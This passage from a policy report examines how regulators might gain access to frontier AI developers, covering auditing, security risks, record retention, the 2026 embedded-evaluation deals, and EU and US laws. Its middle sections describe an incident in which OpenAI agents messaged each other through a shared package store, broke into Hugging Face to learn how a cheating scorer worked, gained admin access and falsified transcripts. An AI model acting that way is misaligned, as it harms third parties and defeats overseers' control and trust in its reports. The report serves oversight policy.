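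There are other reasons not to turn these results directly into law. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks took five numbers as input and had three tiny hidden layers, and the data were synthetic. Even the lie-detection task used short replies from a benchmark, with the lies labelled for the probe. A real auditor rarely has such labels, and can't pick the best of 64 attempts without knowing the right answers. "Compute" also meant only the size of the probe, so the finding that it rarely helped detect lies doesn't show how much compute an auditor would need to run a frontier model through thousands of long tasks. None of the tasks measured what an auditor gains from training data, logs or permission to retrain the model.

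Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose of an audit. Their replay method lets the official put off deciding whether she needs activations until she has a question that requires them, as long as Oxbow keeps the weights and complete transcripts.

### How much an auditor has to take on trust

The manipulation task is a small version of a problem that affects every audit. Oxbow could send the auditor's questions to a tamer model than the one its customers use. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, based partly on how much it relies on the company's word. They recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, which requires more non-public information,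 relies less on the company's statements and looks at the organisation as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and want developers to start testing the methods these levels would need.

When Oxbow releases a model, it could already send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model. An auditor who arrives a year later can use it to check that she has the original weights, though it won't prove that Oxbow's servers were running them.

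To answer some questions, an auditor needs access comparable to an employee's. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and staff from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Outside customers can't query these monitoring systems, so querying the public product would not have tested them properly. An evaluator with this access can also follow a lead from a log to the code and then to the person who wrote it, without making a separate request each time.

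Even a thorough audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This is a reason to give auditors a permanent interface they can return to, rather than a single inspection.

### What access costs in security

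Deeper access means that more can be stolen or carelessly leaked. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate these dangers using an access-risk matrix that compares types of access with types of harm. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it.

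| What the evaluator can do | Dangers rated high |
|---|---|
| Send queries | Bypassing the model's safeguards |
| Read weights and activations | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Change weights or activations | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, use as a weapon, access that outlasts the audit |
| See system prompts and settings | None |
| See training data | Rebuilding the model's capabilities, accidental exposure |
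| See test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Use the tools connected to the model | Access that outlasts the audit |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the audit |

The ratings are informed guesses based on published research and three workshops. Thirty-nine experts contributed to the project, which Google supported. Hurel and colleagues looked at private evaluators and independent researchers, not regulators, and many of their examples come from outside AI evaluation. The matrix doesn't include estimates of how often anything will go wrong, so it can't supply the figure for leaks and misuse in the rule for deciding when to reserve access, but it can help the official see where that figure will be largest.

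Auditors want permission to change a model so they can retrain it, and this is the most dangerous permission they seek. Working on a disposable copy keeps them from tampering with the model Oxbow sells, but a copy without its safeguards is more dangerous if stolen.

Giving outsiders their own copies is especially risky. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta could have cancelled a researcher's account, but it could not recall files that strangers had downloaded. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

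Under on-site review, an auditor reads Oxbow's documents or runs her tests on its premises without keeping a copy of the material. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information only to some members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. For physical protection, Oxbow can also use a secure room where it bans phones and internet connections and records every session.

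Restricted copying applies the same idea to software, much like the arrangement Casper and colleagues describe. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatically expiring accounts, hardware login keys, and closed "no-export" environments that release only test results. They also recommend trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that shield data from the rest of the machine. With the right design, these could hide Oxbow's weights from the auditor and the auditor's tests from Oxbow.

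Auditors need to hide their tests because a company that knows them can train its model to pass. If Oxbow's staff inspect everything that leaves the secure room, they may learn what the auditor is looking for, or withhold an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. A law that permits these inspections therefore needs to specify what the company may remove and who settles disputes. Engineers also need time to build a closed environment that works with a frontier model, which is a good reason to start before an incident.

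Records pose less of a security problem if they stay where they are. If Oxbow keeps its own logs and weights for longer, it has more to guard, but no new organisation holds a copy. The regulator can reserve the right to see them without taking custody. Oxbow could still alter or delete evidence, so it should regularly send the regulator fingerprints of the logs as well as the weights, so that the regulator can detect missing or altered files.

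### Features that have to be in the chip

A few oversight mechanisms depend on hardware. The most developed proposals would check where chips are, because governments want to know whether exported chips have ended up in countries where they are banned. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

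A chip has to sign its reply to a location check with a secret key, or a different chip nearby could answer for it. Software can add location checks to chips that already contain a protected key, but nobody can securely install a key in millions of chips that lack one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location checks before export. By the end of that year, Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

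Knowing where Oxbow's chips are would help a regulator find an undeclared data centre, but it wouldn't reveal what the chips were computing. Hardware that could securely report which training run a chip had worked on would be more useful to an auditor but is further from practical use. Companies run AI chips for years, so if the chips lack a feature that later proves necessary, auditors could have to wait for much of a generation of hardware to wear out.

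### What to keep from the start

The official doesn't need a copy of everything Oxbow owns. These records are fairly cheap to keep, and expensive or impossible to rebuild:

- **Weights of every version that Oxbow releases or uses widely inside the company.** With them, an auditor can run new tests on an old model. They need strong protection from theft.
- **Complete transcripts of agents' work, including system prompts, tool results and raw chains of thought.** Oxbow could keep all of its internal transcripts for a fixed period. Customers' conversations raise privacy problems, so it might keep only those connected with an incident.
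- **Monitoring logs that the models cannot edit.** No later test can establish which servers an agent contacted last month.
- **Checkpoints from before and after each main stage of training.** A handful would answer many of the same questions as hundreds, with fewer files to guard.
- **Records of each training run.** These should list the data, the computing power used, the changes made partway through and the people responsible.
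- **Fingerprints of all these files, held by the regulator.** They take up almost no space and expose no secrets, but Oxbow has to create them before anyone has a reason to alter the evidence.

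## What happened in 2026 when access was voluntary

A regulator would not need to reserve a right of access if developers reliably let outsiders in when it mattered. In 2026 OpenAI let investigators in after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and within weeks both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Nobody had a legal right to this access, so these events are the best evidence yet of how far the official in charge of Oxbow could rely on developers' goodwill.

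### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents four days later.

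On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the results on 26 August, 44 days after the last significant attack. By comparison, the American regulators who investigated the 2010 flash crash had legal powers and took almost five months.

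The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself contributed.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, although OpenAI had never switched on the check for cheating.

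The company's own account, published the same day, gives more weight to agents looking up solutions online, which it identifies as a primary cause of the incident, though it also describes their reasoning about the scorer. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different fixes, because blocking access to answers would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer from trying to deceive its examiner.

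The investigators also found that agents had learned to falsify their transcripts, making one command appear while a different one ran. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes they found were small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

### What the terms kept out of reach

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. Some of the most important events happened outside those dates. By OpenAI's account, agents left their first message for one another on 12 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't recognize its significance. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. What the company knew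 in May bears on whether anyone should trust its safeguards, but the public has only OpenAI's account of what it knew.

The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the safeguards worked, whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. That may well be right, but nobody outside the company has checked it. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The allegation is unproven, and the August investigation can neither support nor weaken it because it did not examine whether there was a broader pattern.

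About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. There are sensible reasons to lock away a model that has just broken into another company, but the investigators could only read what the agents had written. They couldn't, for example, rerun the episode without the impossible tasks to see whether the attack would still have happened.

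The investigators got much better evidence on their third visit. For the first two, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, selected by searching for the message board's name. To test how complete this larger set was, they took 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If OpenAI had not asked them back, they would have had to publish using only the smaller set.

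Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free credits. Copies of the same model made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that in one case its summary didn't make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. They didn't catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

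OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Their private version had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some detail about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that, beyond the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

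In a footnote that may be more revealing than the redactions, the investigators write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt them. They deserve credit for the disclosure, but investigators who depend on developers for future invitations have a reason to be gentle.

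### The promises of September

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to allowing this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment with "employee-like access". Reuters reported that Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

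Taken literally, the September pledges promised a great deal. Companies let employees see much of their business because employees agree not to publish it. The pledges offered an employee's access with almost a journalist's freedom to report. Unsurprisingly, the companies' lawyers later had trouble with that combination.

In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The one-page accord contains nothing about how the reviews should work, and Trump described it as "morally binding", so developers are free to decide what would satisfy it.

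More than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

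### The argument over publication

By October, the companies and the evaluators were negotiating over who would control the reports. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic told the agency that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For firms it had not worked with, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. A right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". It would matter most if it applied to Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which Anthropic had chosen as its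 first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

OpenAI said it didn't want approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is roughly what happened in August. It is better than a veto because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

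### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Contact with staff | Publication |
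|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unspecified | Not in the access OpenAI listed for it | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Employees OpenAI approves | Two reports, subject to redaction |
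| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Researchers OpenAI makes available for context | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unspecified | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

METR's assessment has the most useful subject, a training run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. OpenAI's findings support this, since its monitors showed severe forms of unauthorised communication rising during a training run. METR can now sample checkpoints from a run, read the monitoring records and set its own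 priorities within the run, none of which the August investigators could do with the July model. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is still narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement about its scope.

Apollo Research got the longest fixed stay. Six of its staff will examine training, tests and internal use at OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain its working conditions an essential part of the deal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. That promise is useful, but outsiders who can't see a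 withheld document will struggle to tell whether it contains a trade secret or is just embarrassing to OpenAI.

The rules on talking to employees are tighter. Apollo Research may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If somebody who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reported. An engineer worried about her own team therefore couldn't discuss it with them in substance without her employer knowing. The assessors also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the assessors can say so, according to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

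In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought and a large number of past transcripts. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI vets the staff and decides on requests for more access. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

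The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Transluce's terms would have blocked most of the August report, which was almost entirely about such a model. OpenAI gave outsiders less freedom to publish in November than it had in August, when the incident was already public.

Goodfire's work looks the least like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. This may do more for safety than another report would, but outside officials will learn less from it. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

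### Reasons and replies

One of the developers' reasons for these limits was that embedded evaluators might carry a company's secrets to a rival. The danger is real because so few organisations do this work. METR, for instance, had already studied internal models at four competing developers. In the October talks, the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's November protocols address this problem directly with cooling-off periods, but they give no reason why an assessor shouldn't talk privately to an engineer.

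Trade secrets are a harder case. One person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how the July model was trained could help a competitor, but they could also help explain why its agents behaved as they did. Some redaction is reasonable here, but that doesn't mean the company should decide how much.

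OpenAI also told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The first claim is somewhat overstated, since evaluators had published their minimum conditions two months before and Transluce will document its terms using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It would be fairer to say that there was no standard both sides had accepted. The second claim will be easy to check in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a follow-up lasting about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If that goes ahead as described, the November restrictions will look much more like a cautious start.

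The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised more.

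All three have a grievance against the company, but they also know how it works, and the published terms support their main claim. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Even if the dismissals were justified, their former colleagues may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything that isn't plainly authorised. OpenAI's statement to NPR addressed the programme but not the dismissals.

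Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what outsiders investigate. That standard would rule out the August report, from which the public learned a good deal it would not otherwise have known. It seems better to treat independence as a matter of degree and ask which conclusions each restriction puts in doubt.

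### What a legal right would have changed

Developers were more willing to grant access voluntarily in 2026 than a cynic would have predicted. OpenAI quickly gave investigators access and supplied more material when they complained about gaps, and the investigators published unflattering findings. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and OpenAI linked the November agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. METR's pilot study in February and March, which involved four companies and followed no comparable scandal, is better evidence that developers will cooperate without such pressure, though it too went ahead on terms that needed the companies' agreement.

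A legal right would have made the most difference to the range of questions an investigator could ask. An official with a general power to investigate could have asked what OpenAI's internal team saw in May and whom it told, and could have traced the agents' activity after 13 July. A narrower right to test models would not have covered any of that, so the benefit would depend heavily on how the statute was worded.

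A power to interview employees in private would also have removed the approved list and the duty to involve OpenAI when somebody else came forward. Employees would have needed protection against dismissal, or they might still have kept quiet.

The law would have guaranteed inspectors the time and data that OpenAI eventually gave. They could have returned without an invitation and chosen their own search terms from the first day. They could also have demanded supervised tests of the locked model in a secure room. Those tests may still be possible, because OpenAI says it encrypted the model, and a duty to keep the weights would ensure that they remain possible. An official might still decide that running the model again was too dangerous.

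A statute can give officials full access and still forbid them to publish what they find. Under such a law, the regulator would have known more in August, but everyone else might have known less. The legislature would have to specify separately what inspectors may publish and who settles trade secret disputes. But officials with a right of access wouldn't have to worry, as the August investigators did, that a harsh report might prevent their next visit.

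A legal right of access would not have removed several of the worst limits on the investigation. There were only three investigators, and they relied on a model related to the ones at fault. Most of the transcripts were missing stretches of activity, often because the agents' virtual machines had reset. More staff and better logs would have helped.

Compulsion might also have reduced OpenAI's cooperation. The investigators describe its researchers as forthcoming, and nine of them spoke at some length during a busy period. The company also raised the investigators' data-processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Employees who face an official with the power to penalise their company are likely to bring a lawyer and answer only the questions they are asked. A regulator could keep much of this goodwill by accepting voluntary access wherever it is good enough and using the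 legal right only when a developer refuses. The American audit inspectors gained access in China once refusal carried a penalty, and nobody had to impose it.

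## What current laws and bills reserve

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). American states with frontier AI laws mostly collect reports instead. A bill in Congress would go further than the state laws, but it hasn't passed. To compare these laws and bills, it helps to ask who may inspect, what they may inspect, what triggers an inspection, how soon it can happen, and what follows.

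### Europe's right to evaluate a model

A European official would probably start by requesting documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it complies, even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.

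*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, evaluate a model for either of two reasons. The first is to check whether the developer complies with the Act, which the Office may do only when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, which applies only to the most powerful models. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law and the bill in Congress set their thresholds ten times higher.

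The official must request documents before she requests access to the model if she acts on the compliance ground, but not if she acts on the systemic-risk ground. Article 92 mentions an alert from the Commission's scientific panel as an occasion for a systemic-risk investigation, but the words "in particular" allow other occasions, so she wouldn't have to wait for an incident or a failed test. She would still have to consult the board on which member states sit and give Oxbow her purpose and reasons in writing. Courts will have to settle how strong those reasons must be to satisfy proportionality.

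Before demanding access, the Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue might persuade her that she doesn't need to evaluate Oxbow's model, or it might use up several of the ten weeks before release.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lists what the Commission may ask for: the ordinary programming interface, internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can set minimum speeds, so Oxbow can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators roughly this access in September, but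 the Commission can require it in a binding decision.

It can also make Oxbow switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This keeps the tests secret from Oxbow. But the Greek wiretaps are a reason to keep some record of every session. If Oxbow stops logging the sessions, somebody else should log them, but the regulation doesn't require the Commission to.

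The Commission could use Article 92 and the implementing regulation to test what OpenAI's July agents were capable of, but neither mentions interviews with staff. To learn what OpenAI's employees had noticed in May, the Commission would have to ask in writing and rely on the company to answer fully.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do an evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The four groups that signed with OpenAI in November include some of the most experienced people. The regulation doesn't exclude them, but the Commission would have to consider their recent contracts. Oxbow may object to an expert but has no veto.

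If Oxbow refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a €10 billion turnover, the limit is €300 million. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

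In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market. The implementing regulation allows these interim measures only where there is both a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. If Oxbow followed every rule but its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to go through an evaluation and Article 93, which takes longer.

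### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission used Article 91 to request information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. It sent one, about model security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, to recipients including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

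Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) presents the requests as a response to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. That may explain the questions about security. The Commission would have asked about copyright anyway, so the number of companies that received a letter is weak evidence of how worried it was.

Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said at a briefing on 11 September that providers should "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model. The article notes that the Commission had not publicly raised that power in connection with particular incidents before. The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October it was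 still reviewing the companies' replies, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported. Accounts of enforcement up to then describe letters and answers rather than tests of models, so the Commission had apparently not yet used the employee-level access in the regulation.

### What American states ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report on their models but doesn't give anyone outside the company the right to examine a model and check those reports. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework, which is its plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its own assessments of the risks from using its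 models internally, normally every three months.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the definition explains why the attack on Hugging Face fell outside it. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone gets at a model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
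- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in July, but nobody was killed or hurt, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Deception comes closest to qualifying, since the agents had learned to falsify their transcripts. But they were in a test at the time, and OpenAI could have argued that the falsified transcripts showed no greater risk of catastrophe. The drafters tied loss of control to physical injury, which makes sense for a runaway machine but much less for software that is most likely to harm other computers.

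California has also considered bills about the auditors themselves. As first introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have had the state recognise private bodies that could certify developers who volunteered. Such schemes can make it easier to find a competent auditor, but they don't require Oxbow to give one access.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works much like SB 53. Developers must publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill that went to committee in July 2026, would add access by requiring large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. They would have to show the verifier unredacted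 documents and any other materials "reasonably necessary" to check that they follow their own frameworks. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier with no financial tie to them, and after that they would have to use one accredited by the state.

Under A. 11636, officials would decide by July 2028 how much access verifiers need. The state could then learn from the first audits before setting a standard, which seems sensible because the right level of access depends so much on the question being audited. Until then, Oxbow and its verifier would have to agree on what access is reasonably necessary, and Oxbow would choose and pay the verifier.

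Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, but only from 2028. So none of the three states lets an outsider into Oxbow today.

### Who would get in under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would create the most detailed American right of access. It sorts developers by computing power and money rather than, as Saxena suggests, by what a system can do:

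| Class of developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model at release; report critical incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
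| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

None of these duties depends on a finding of danger. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. That could become a problem as training grows more efficient, because a small company might train a dangerous model that falls below the thresholds.

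Section 4(c) covers the annual audit of a large developer. The auditor's main task is to check whether the company has followed its own framework, not whether that framework is good enough. The auditor must get "timely access" to the materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for this check, but the company may require the auditor to read on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

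Section 5 assigns that harder question to the licensed verifiers of very large developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, they would have access "at any time". The bill itself is a little weaker, since it provides for timely access "upon request", which leaves room to argue about what is timely. The words "at any time" appear in a different provision, which lets the Commerce Department order an assessment outside the normal schedule to check earlier findings, to see whether a company has corrected a fault, or to follow a significant change in risk.

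Verifiers would have several things that OpenAI's assessors lacked in November. The company's security rules for verifiers would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and verifiers would have to describe any serious limits on their access. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so the company couldn't edit it first. Officials could also read the supporting materials. The company would still redact the public version, but the Commerce Department would review the redactions within 30 days if a federal official or a participating state attorney general thought the company had removed too much.

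The government's access to the annual audits under section 4 is less clear. One clause gives officials only the redacted report on request, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. Congress would do well to clarify which it intends.

The verifier must also make a difficult judgment about whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, given the probability and size of both. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities. If they are right, two honest verifiers could read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions. Access would still be useful, since both would at least report the same facts.

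The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Companies would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the department licensed the first one able to take on a client, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If the department took the full 180 days and issued that licence the same day, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law.

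### A power to act only in an emergency

Section 8 of the bill sets a much higher threshold for intervention. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A verifier that found such an imminent risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

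Orders would come in two stages. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 more to decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before a 45-day provisional order lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

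The bill grants a right to inspect AI systems without evidence of danger, but requires considerable evidence before they can be stopped. These provisions are coherent together, and they answer the concern that every inspection is in effect a licensing requirement.

However, the threshold for an emergency may be lower than the name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of the harms above. Under a literal reading, a material risk that exists today counts as present even if the harm is years away, so the Secretary could act well before most people would call the risk imminent. The sponsors probably don't intend this, and a clearer definition would prevent a lawsuit.

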